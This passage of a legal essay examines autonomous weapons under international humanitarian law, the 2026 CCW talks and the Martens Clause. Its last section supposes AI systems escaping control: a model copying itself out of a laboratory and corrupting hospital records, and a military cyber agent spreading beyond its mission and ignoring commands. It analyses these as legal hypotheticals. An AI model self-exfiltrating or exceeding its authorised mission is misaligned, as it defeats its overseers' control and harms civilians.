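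Sari reaches a different conclusion about timing. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which individual person or object is the target. An officer who launches a drone against enemy tanks can do much of this beforehand by testing the sensors, studying the terrain and deciding that tanks of a given type are military objectives. But she cannot verify the particular tank, because nobody has found it yet. Sari argues that the duty applies to the person or object the weapon selects, so she cannot fully meet it when she launches the drone.

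This is a problem for the ICRC's position as well as for the weapon's supporters. The rule of proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so, as Sari notes, an attacker must verify the target before weighing civilian harm. If the officer could not finish verifying the target at launch, she could not finish weighing the harm either. One possible conclusion is that such a weapon is unlawful whenever nobody supervises it closely enough to complete the check. Another is that the machine may lawfully finish the check, which would undermine the ICRC's view that people can never delegate a legal assessment. Sari's division of the duty does not by itself rule out either conclusion.

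The Protocol requires only feasible precautions, and the officer cannot check what her drone has found if the enemy jams the radio link. It would be strange if that excused her completely, since article 57 also governs the choice of weapon, and she chose one she might be unable to supervise.

When states debated the definition in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the system operates. The claim that no human makes the judgements is therefore true of only some uses, depending on how much the operator could foresee.

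### A warship and a town

Lawyers often test these arguments on scenarios. The *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, collects such scenarios for land, sea and air. Two simple scenarios show how widely the answers can differ.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once the crew switches it on, it finds, tracks and shoots down incoming threats without further input. If a ship far from land expects a missile attack, almost anything that flies at it with the speed and course of a missile will be a missile, which is a military objective by nature, and there are few civilians nearby to harm. The captain does not know which missile will come or when, but can foresee every likely strike well enough to judge it. The crew can also check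 civilian flight routes beforehand and stop the gun. If the ship moves to a harbour beside an airport, the crew must reassess and may have to switch the system off.

Suppose an army sends a drone over a town for an hour with instructions to attack adults who carry rifles. The profile fits enemy fighters, but also a police officer, a shopkeeper guarding his stock and a fighter on his way to surrender with his rifle held above his head. Even if the operator knows what is happening in the streets at launch, a market may open or the fighters may leave before the hour is up. To judge every possible strike in advance, she would have to foresee the conduct of everyone in the town who might pick up a gun. She can make those judgements if she approves each target over a live link, but then the drone is no longer selecting and attacking targets on its own.

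The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking IHL. It adds that sending many autonomous drones at once might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. Drones that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering people will go on attacking them.

Even so, this does not quite prove that every use against people is unlawful. An army might use a drone for five minutes against uniformed soldiers along a trench line that civilians left months ago. Wood would probably consider this lawful if the drone can recognise a clear surrender. The ICRC would ask what happens when a soldier loses consciousness.

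### From unlawful uses to unlawful weapons

Wood mainly objects that distinction regulates how weapons are used more than the weapons themselves. It limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, he argues, but "cannot underpin any blanket prohibitions for existing or near-future autonomous weapons". He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may mistake civilian construction vehicles for armour. Its use might still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

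The example treats the bulldozer as incidental damage, which is not obviously right. When shrapnel from a burning tank hits a nearby bulldozer, the harm is incidental to an attack on the tank. In Wood's case, the weapon selects the bulldozer and fires at it. A commander who knows that this will sometimes happen seems to be accepting a certain number of attacks on the wrong objects, rather than side effects. IHL tolerates honest and reasonable mistakes, but it is harder to call a mistake honest if the commander has a good estimate of how often it will occur.

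Wood's general point about uses still holds, so these rules cannot justify a ban on *all* autonomous weapons. The Phalanx on the open sea is a sufficient counterexample. But the Protocol also forbids attackers to use weapons whose effects they cannot limit, as Wood accepts. The ICRC argues from this that some autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves. It reasons that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a system will do cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects, so using it amounts to "blind firing". The ICRC thinks this is probably true of weapons whose machine-learning software changes after launch, and of complex swarms that develop behaviour nobody programmed.

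This is a good answer to Wood about unpredictable systems, but it is less convincing about systems that are merely opaque. Engineers may not be able to explain why a neural network classifies an image as a tank but still know from thousands of trials how often it is wrong. Commanders already rely on such statistics when they fire artillery, since no two shells land in exactly the same place. However, shells scatter around a point that a human has chosen, while a classifier's errors fall on things that resemble the target profile. The test results also apply only in conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy has good reason to change those conditions.

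The first tier of a treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, as the ICRC recommends. The second tier would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons may attack, how long and how widely they operate, and the scale of their use. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a human would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them. Current practice is already close to these rules in many respects. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But it sees armies moving towards more mobile weapons and a wider range of targets.

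### The Minab school strike

A case from the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran only partly fits the argument about autonomous weapons. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

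On these accounts, Maven helped people choose targets in that strike but did not apply force itself, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The ICRC and Sari put such decision-support systems in a separate category. A ban on autonomous weapons, however strict, would not have covered Maven's role in the strike.

The duty in article 57 to verify targets would still have applied as customary law. If the reports are right, the main legal issue is whether the people who planned the strike did everything feasible to check that the building was still a military objective. Planners can lawfully rely on old intelligence if nothing better is reasonably available, but ignored warnings would greatly weaken that defence. The pace could also matter, since 1,000 targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so that is not the time spent on each target, but a commander who sets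 such a pace also decides how much checking is feasible.

The strike on the school at Minab is awkward for people who trust human control, which failed there, and for people who trust software, which may have helped set the pace and supplied the target. It also complicates the argument for a ban, because a human can approve a strike without making any of the judgements that distinction and proportionality require. If that happened at Minab, the premise that no human makes these judgements could also be true of weapons that nobody calls autonomous.

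### What states agreed in September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW has worked on autonomous weapons for years. In 2023, the CCW's parties gave it a mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let delegates negotiate the content of rules before anyone decided whether they would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says all 128 parties agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use.

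The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Before its adoption, the chair stated for the United Nations record how delegates understood this definition. It depends on what a system can do, so a maker cannot avoid it by saying that the system has another main purpose. It excludes attacks on a specific target or group of targets that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. It applies if the attackers specify only a category of target and the system finds the members. Ireland had objected that the exclusion was a loophole, since a formation that an operator identified at launch may have moved or surrendered by the time the weapon arrives.

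Negotiators also struggled to go beyond existing law. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, combined restatements of IHL with several new limits, some of which were later dropped.

| Provision | Relation to existing IHL | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using systems that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering | Restates the general rules on weapons | The chair's account of the final report still includes prohibitions |
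| Ban on using systems whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit | Applies the rule on limiting effects and makes foresight explicit | Kept in the July draft |
| Human judgement and control suited to the context | States disagree on whether it adds anything | The chair lists it in the final report |
| Duty to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | Goes beyond the general rules, which mainly govern use | The chair deleted it on 3 September |
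| Restriction of use to military objects | Adds a limit, since IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes | Gone by the July draft |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Would be new | The ICRC proposed it in August; absent from the chair's account of the final report |

The December draft also contained a version of the Martens Clause, as well as measures for deactivating systems and stopping them from changing their own mission.

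The deletion of the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling may be the most discouraging for supporters of AI red lines, because that paragraph came closest to the bans on development in the Global Call's examples. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

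States agreed on the wording of the provision on human judgement but not on its legal effect. The ICRC argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions already require human judgement, in which case the provision restates existing law. It adds a new requirement if those rules allow more to be left to machines. Türkiye told the meeting that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. It also declined to accept the agreed formulations as settled customary law. Russia later said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. A government that cited the report as evidence of new customary law would therefore face these recorded objections.

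In August the ICRC had asked states to go further and prohibit the development and use of any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also wanted to restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC thinks that targeting people with autonomous weapons will nearly always risk breaking the law, but it does not claim that the law already contains a complete ban, and it described its proposed provisions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It also argues that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons after a war, and that human rights law lets police officers use force only as a last resort.

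### The mandate of November 2026

By the time the review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, the main dispute was whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two competing plans. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls.

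The conference kept the later date but did not agree to negotiate a protocol. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, dates the decision to 20 November and says that the experts will keep drafting a regulatory document until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, dates the agreement to Saturday 21 November. It reports that most states favour a binding agreement but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant.

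The compromise lets both camps keep working on the same text. States that want a treaty can draft provisions suitable for one, and states that oppose a treaty can argue in 2028 that the document should remain guidance. If the opponents succeed, the general rules of IHL will still apply to every attack, but the new limits on autonomous weapons will bind only the governments that choose to adopt them.

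## The Martens Clause and what it can prohibit

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would allow an autonomous weapon that followed them perfectly, but many people think it would still be wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. The Martens Clause is the part of IHL most likely to give that view legal force, because its text lists humanity and public conscience alongside custom. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about what legal effect the clause has.

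### A compromise about occupation

The clause began as a way to resolve a dispute about occupied territory. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies. As Human Rights Watch recounts, smaller states resisted because the proposed rules, taken from the draft code of 1874, seemed to protect civilians too little. Belgium and others feared that an occupier would treat residents who took up arms as criminals and shoot them. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, ended the deadlock with a declaration that went into the preamble. The declaration meant that resistance fighters whom the new rules did not cover could at least appeal to general principles.

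States later put the clause in the withdrawal articles of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to make clear that a government leaving a convention stays bound by customary law. They also put it in the first article of Additional Protocol I.

| | Hague Convention II, 1899 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", in cases outside the Hague Regulations | "In cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements" |
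| Whom it protects | "populations and belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" |
| What protects them | "the principles of international law" | The same |
| Where the principles come from | "usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity", "the requirements of the public conscience" | "established custom", "the principles of humanity", "the dictates of public conscience" |

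The 1977 drafters removed the words that had made the clause look temporary, but they kept an ambiguity. In both versions, people are protected by principles of international law that come from humanity and conscience. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether those principles must already be law or whether humanity is enough to make them law. Both versions also describe people in wartime terms, so it is doubtful whether the clause applies outside war.

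### Reminder, guide or source of law

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain took this position before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the nuclear weapons case. It accepted that the absence of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful, but said that anyone who calls the weapon unlawful must find a prohibition elsewhere. The United States took a similar position in the CCW talks. According to Human Rights Watch, it said that the clause is "not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". It accepted, though, that humanity and conscience were relevant to the ethics of automated warfare.

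Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes two thirds of the clause redundant, since custom would apply anyway, and lawyers normally try to give every term in a treaty some meaning. The objection is weaker here than usual because Martens was trying to break a deadlock at the conference, and diplomats in that position often choose words that sound generous but don't commit anyone to anything.

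The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese used the clause as a guide to interpretation, arguing that judges should read a doubtful rule of IHL in the way that best fits humanity and public conscience. He presided over *Kupreškić* (2000), a war crimes case about a massacre in the Bosnian village of Ahmići, and the judges followed this approach. They denied that humanity and conscience had become independent sources of law. But they relied on both in concluding that custom forbids reprisals against civilians, despite little state practice to support such a rule, and critics thought even that went too far.

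Cassese's method could matter for autonomous weapons because Article 57 of the Protocol does not specify whether a machine may finish verifying a target after launch, the problem Sari raises. A judge who followed Cassese could decide that a human must finish the check, because that reading is more consistent with humanity. A government could answer, as Russia does, that the more accurate system is the more humane one, so the clause helps only if the judge already has a view of what humanity requires.

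Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana went much further in his dissent from the 1996 opinion. He treated the clause as sufficient authority in itself for holding that considerations of humanity can govern military conduct, so a weapon can be unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it. He thought the practical effect of these considerations could change, so they might permit a method of warfare in one age and forbid it in another. He looked for evidence of the public conscience in what states had said, above all in General Assembly resolutions.

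The majority did not choose between these positions. Russia had told the ICJ that the clause might no longer apply, since the Geneva Conventions and their protocols had supplied the complete code that states were waiting for in 1899. The judges disagreed, declaring that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and calling it an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology. But they used it only to confirm that existing humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. If they had treated it as an independent source of law, they would have had to decide whether nuclear weapons offend humanity or the public conscience, which they did not attempt.

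### The argument from humanity

In 2018 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic applied the clause to weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. They derived two duties from the principles of humanity.

One duty is to treat people humanely. A soldier needs compassion to want to limit harm, and judgement to work out how to do so. A machine has never felt pain and cannot empathise with someone who does, and its programmers cannot prepare it for every situation it may face.

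The other duty is to respect human life and dignity. Human Rights Watch argues that most people have an inborn reluctance to kill, which sometimes leads them to spare people they could lawfully kill, and that robots lack this reluctance. Dignity concerns how the decision to kill is made. Whoever takes a life should understand its value, which an algorithm cannot do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, said that targeted people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

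The argument about compassion is open to challenge because no weapon feels compassion. The duty of humane treatment falls on people, so the argument has to be about the soldier who activates the system. She does not know whom it will kill, so she has no chance to pity that person or hold her fire. But a gunner who shells a position twenty kilometres away is in much the same situation, and IHL allows him to fire. Emotions are also an unreliable safeguard. Human Rights Watch concedes that fear and anger lead soldiers to harm civilians, and that machines feel neither.

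Dignity is a better basis for a ban because improving the software would not remove the objection. Heyns distinguished whether machines can target properly from whether they should hold "the power of life and death over humans" even if they can. Anyone making this argument still has to explain why death by autonomous drone is a greater indignity than death in an artillery barrage. Perhaps it is because the drone selects a person by matching a body to a target profile, while a shell kills whoever is in its blast. If so, the argument supports the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, but not a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets, because a naval gun that shoots down missiles reduces nobody to an object.

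The Holy See, which takes part in the CCW talks as a state, made a related argument in April 2018. It said that an autonomous weapon "could never be a morally responsible subject", because no collection of algorithms can replace the human capacity for moral judgement. On this view, letting such a system decide to kill is unacceptable even if it would choose well. The Holy See also feared that these weapons might treat as normal some conduct that morality and public conscience forbid but no rule explicitly outlaws, which is roughly the kind of gap Martens wrote his clause to cover.

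An army lawyer would reply that the commander is the one morally responsible, whatever the weapon. This is persuasive when the commander could foresee the strike, but much less so when she could not. Moral unacceptability also makes a weapon illegal only if Shahabuddeen was right about the clause. Otherwise it is a reason to write a new rule, and opponents of these weapons often use it that way. According to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC's president was asking for a binding instrument when the UN and the Red Cross warned in August 2026 that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

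### What the polls asked

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons also offend the public conscience. Following the jurist Theodor Meron, it considers the opinions of both the public and governments. Its evidence of public opinion begins with four polls.

| Year | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Americans | View of the "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
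| 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | View of developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
| 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | View of their use, after a note that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" | 56% opposed |
| 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support international efforts to ban them | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |

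Later Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in 2018 and 2020, put opposition at 61 percent. The majorities are consistent but not large, and "dictates" suggests something firmer than 56 percent. Wording probably matters too. The 2017 pollsters mentioned moral implications just before asking for an opinion, and a Belgian gives up little by favouring international efforts. The most revealing figure may be from 2015, when 34 percent of all respondents rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions, which is an objection of principle. Others worried about unreliability, proliferation or accountability, which better engineering or regulation might address.

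In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opinions are. Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, or that the weapons would protect American troops. That sounds more like ordinary opinion on defence policy than like conscience. In the 2013 poll, however, 73 percent of active-duty military personnel opposed the weapons, although they can only have been a small part of a national sample.

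Human Rights Watch acknowledges that polls are not enough by themselves, partly because responses depend on the question and people may answer without much moral reflection.

### General Assembly votes

Votes in the UN General Assembly are closer to the evidence that Shahabuddeen used. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first resolution passed by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) records 161 votes for the second, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records 156 for the third. In October 2026 support rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous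 weapons*. Support tends to be slightly higher in the full Assembly, which adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

These are large majorities, but the resolutions do not declare autonomous weapons unlawful. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". A government can support that request and still believe existing law permits the weapons. The concerns that Stop Killer Robots quotes from the 2025 resolution are mostly about security, including arms races, miscalculation and proliferation. The Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons did call the use of those weapons illegal, but even those resolutions did not persuade the ICJ.

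Fewer countries support more demanding proposals. At the review conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About sixty more had voted for the resolution three weeks earlier.

Russia and Belarus voted against both the 2023 and the 2024 resolutions, while China, Israel and Türkiye abstained both times. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them in abstaining in 2024. The last four have since left the Mine Ban Treaty over the threat from Russia. Their caution about autonomous weapons may have the same cause, in which case it reflects security concerns more than conscience.

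Human Rights Watch also infers from governments' statements that the public conscience is against weapons without human control. It reasons that nearly all governments want humans to keep control over the use of force, and that requiring human control is in effect the same as banning weapons without it. This inference depends on governments meaning the same thing by control, and the reservations that Russia and Türkiye expressed in September 2026 show that they do not.

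### Scientists, faith leaders and companies

Human Rights Watch gives experts' statements more weight than polls because experts have usually thought about the subject for longer than poll respondents. Its examples include a 2013 call for a ban from more than 270 experts and a 2015 open letter signed by more than 3,500 scientists and 20,000 others. In 2018 more than 2,850 people and 223 organisations pledged not to take part in making or using the weapons.

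The scientists' signatures are good evidence about technical danger and an arms race, which the 2015 letter emphasised when it warned of the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They are less clearly evidence of a moral consensus. The religious statements address morality more directly. In 2014 more than 160 leaders from Buddhism, Christianity, Islam and Judaism called the weapons "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". But people choose whether to sign open letters, and nobody collects signatures from the scientists or clergy who disagree.

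Conduct that involves a sacrifice might be better evidence, but the example Human Rights Watch cited is now weaker. In 2018, Google agreed to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after more than 3,000 employees protested. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. The Maven system, which Palantir had taken over, later helped American forces choose targets in Iran.

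### Whether the clause can ban a weapon by itself

No court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone. The American tribunal that tried the Krupp industrialists after the Second World War called it a "legal yardstick" for cases the treaties do not cover, but found the written rules clear enough to decide the case without it. Supporters can reply that judges have had few opportunities, since governments seldom take each other to court over weapons. That reply is less convincing because the International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and still did not find a complete ban.

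Human Rights Watch replies more convincingly that the clause works by leading states to make treaties. At a 1991 ICRC expert meeting on blinding lasers, ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that decisions to restrict a weapon should take particular account of the clause's criteria. In December 1995 the European Parliament declared that deliberate blinding violated custom, humanity and the public conscience, and urged states to ratify the new protocol against the lasers. The clause gave critics legal terms for expressing their revulsion, but the prohibition came from the protocol. Human Rights Watch also asks for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

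Christopher Greenwood, later a judge at the ICJ, raised the harder objection that public conscience, though it could help persuade states to adopt a treaty, was too vague to be the basis of a separate rule. Judges do apply some vague standards. To decide whether civilian harm was excessive, they ask what a reasonable commander would have thought, but they can answer that on the facts of one attack. To ban a weapon for offending the public conscience, they would have to decide whose opinions count and how large a majority is enough, with no guidance from the clause. A banned weapon might also become lawful again if opinion changed.

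Russia and the United States, which build autonomous weapons, are among the governments that oppose new binding instruments and consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). Russia's position has changed considerably. In 2013 its delegate told the UN Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons had serious implications for society, "including the negating of human life". In 2015 Russia called the Martens Clause an integral part of customary law, two decades after suggesting to the ICJ that it might be obsolete.

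Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that a clause about conscience would be useless if the strongest military powers could veto it. Customary rules also do not require every state's agreement. But a court today would probably be as cautious about overriding the major powers as the ICJ was in 1996. Cassese avoids much of this difficulty by using the clause to interpret rules that the major powers already accept. They could dispute a judge's reading of the duty to verify targets, but they could hardly deny that the duty exists.

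### The clause in the CCW text

In the working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS put the Martens Clause in a section of general statements about how IHL applies, ahead of the section that contains the prohibitions. The clause's wording is close to that of the CCW's preamble and protects "the civilian population and the combatants at all times". The draft included a separate request that states ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when they use the weapons. Neither passage stated that a weapon is unlawful because it offends the public conscience.

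In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep all the elements of the draft. Austria complained after the final session that "important paragraphs" had gone, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair, In den Bosch, told the same meeting that the adopted text affirms that IHL applies, but he did not mention the Martens Clause. The public statements therefore do not show whether the clause is in the adopted text. Its loss would change little in law, since it would remain in the CCW's preamble and in Protocol I and would still apply as custom. But campaigners would lose a sentence they could quote when states decide in 2028 whether the new rules should be binding.

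## Whether humanitarian law reaches loss of control

No treaty covers an AI system that has escaped human control. The Martens Clause addresses gaps in treaties, but it belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), most of which applies only to events that form part of a war. If people lost control of a military system during a war, a fair amount of IHL would apply. The scenarios that most worry AI researchers tend to begin in a company's data centre in peacetime, when most of IHL does not apply.

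### When the rules apply

Four things usually have to be true before the rules on attacks apply.

1. An armed conflict exists. In a 1995 ruling in *Tadić*, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found one wherever states use armed force against each other. Protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups, also counts. A riot or a single bombing does not.

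2. A party to the conflict is involved. This means a state, or an armed group organised well enough to plan operations and discipline its members.

3. The conduct is linked to the conflict. In *Kunarac* (2002), the same tribunal asked whether the conflict had played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the crime, his purpose, or the way he did it. Someone who kills a neighbour over a debt commits an ordinary murder even in a war zone.

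4. There is an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". Proportionality and most of the precautions depend on this condition.

Four hypothetical cases give very different results.

| Case | Armed conflict? | Party? | Link? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model copies itself out of a laboratory in peacetime | No | No | No | No |
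| A military cyber agent spreads beyond its mission in wartime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Nobody can switch off a deployed weapon | Yes, until the fighting ends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system acting for no state causes mass deaths | Not by itself | No | No | No |

### A company's model escapes

If a model copied itself from a company's laboratory onto servers abroad and corrupted a hospital's records there, IHL would impose no duty on the company, its home government or the government of the hospital's country, because no state would have used force against another. A war involving the home country would not by itself change this. If a model had escaped from an American laboratory during the 2026 war on Iran, for example, the third condition would have been met only if the model was doing work for that war.

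The amount of damage also does not determine whether IHL applies. IHL applies to a border skirmish but not to a dam collapse, even if the collapse kills more people. It therefore covers no part of the episode, from the decision to train the model to any failure to warn the hospital. Criminal law, product safety law and the duty to prevent cross-border harm may cover parts of it.

### A cyber agent spreads beyond its mission

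An army at war releases a software agent to disable the enemy's air defences, and the agent moves on into civilian power companies and hospitals. The first three conditions hold, but it is less clear whether the spread counts as an attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential statement of the law by a group of experts, generally treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is likely to injure people or damage objects. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts disagreed about whether a system that merely stops working has suffered damage. Governments also disagree, with France considering loss of function sufficient and Israel saying that physical damage is necessary.

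If the operation is an attack, IHL required the commanders to limit the agent's effects, so the main issue is what they could foresee when they launched it. Article 57 also requires them to suspend the attack once they see that it is hitting a hospital, but this is little use if the agent no longer accepts commands. If the operation is not an attack, the commanders still have a weaker duty, which applies to all military operations, to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and hospitals have special protection.

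These duties bind the state and its officers. The launch is the state's own conduct, but the state is responsible under IHL only if it broke a rule, and it may not have broken one if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the spread. Prosecuting an officer would be even harder, because most war crimes of this kind require proof that the officer meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be excessive. An officer who believed the agent would stay inside the air-defence network had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

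*Autonomous Cyber Weapons* cites NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. Several Western governments blamed Russia, which denied it, and no state has been held accountable. NotPetya was a self-spreading program, not an AI agent, but it shows how easily a cyber operation can spread beyond its target country.

The paper proposes treaty language to fill the gap. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for what the system does within its authorised parameters, even if no human chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that its control over the system scored highly enough on the paper's scale and that the harm came from an action outside the programmed parameters. An agent that spreads beyond its mission has left those parameters, so victims of a loss of control could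 have a weaker claim than victims of a system that worked as intended.

### Nobody can switch off the weapon

Many lawful weapons cannot be stopped once fired, but the effects of a bullet or an artillery shell are over in seconds. States have been stricter about weapons that stay dangerous after the user has gone. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". The 1996 protocol on mines applies the same idea to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent of these must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

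The 1907 rule may be the oldest red line on loss of control in the law of war. It has a definite trigger, a deadline and a design requirement that an inspector can test. But it covers only one type of naval mine, and no comparable rule covers autonomous weapons as a class.

If armed robots guarding a front line stop responding to their operators while the war lasts, their commanders must do whatever is feasible to stop any attack on civilians, including destroying the robots. Commanders who knew at the outset that they might lose the link also had to consider that risk when choosing the weapon.

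The law is less certain after a ceasefire. Most of Additional Protocol I stops applying at the general close of military operations. A 2003 protocol to the CCW requires states to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions, but it is unclear whether a robot that is still searching for targets counts as either. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the state might still be responsible for launching a weapon it could not limit. If the cause was a software fault that nobody could have found in testing, there may be no breach. The manufacturer would not have broken IHL merely by selling a defective robot.

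### An AI system acting for no state

The hardest case for humanitarian law would be an AI system with no government behind it that shuts down electricity grids in midwinter, causing thousands of deaths. In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems stated that international humanitarian law puts obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". An AI system therefore cannot be a party to an armed conflict, however destructive it is.

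To decide whether a group is an organised armed group, courts consider, among other things, whether it can make its members obey the basic rules of war. This assumes members who can have legal duties, so ten thousand AI agents might not qualify on their own, even with a division of labour and a chain of command. People directing the agents might form such a group, and prolonged violence between them and a government would make humanitarian law apply. A single catastrophe caused by a few people would more likely fall under criminal law.

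IHL could still apply to a government's response, though not to the deaths that prompted it. If the government bombed a foreign data centre to stop the system, it would probably start an armed conflict with the state where the data centre stood. Its pilots would then have to establish that the building was a military objective and weigh the harm to people who depended on it.

### What IHL requires in peacetime

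Some duties begin before a war. Governments must train their soldiers in the law, provide commanders with legal advisers and make serious violations crimes. Two other duties look more relevant to AI, the duty to review new weapons under article 36 and the duty in article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules.

States review weapons and means or methods of warfare, and a commercial model that writes code is none of these. The boundary may have moved slightly in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition adopted that month, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded, for example, a weather station whose data helps a missile battery but isn't essential to it. The chair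 thought the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it because the sensor or software that identifies a target in a modern network may change from one strike to the next.

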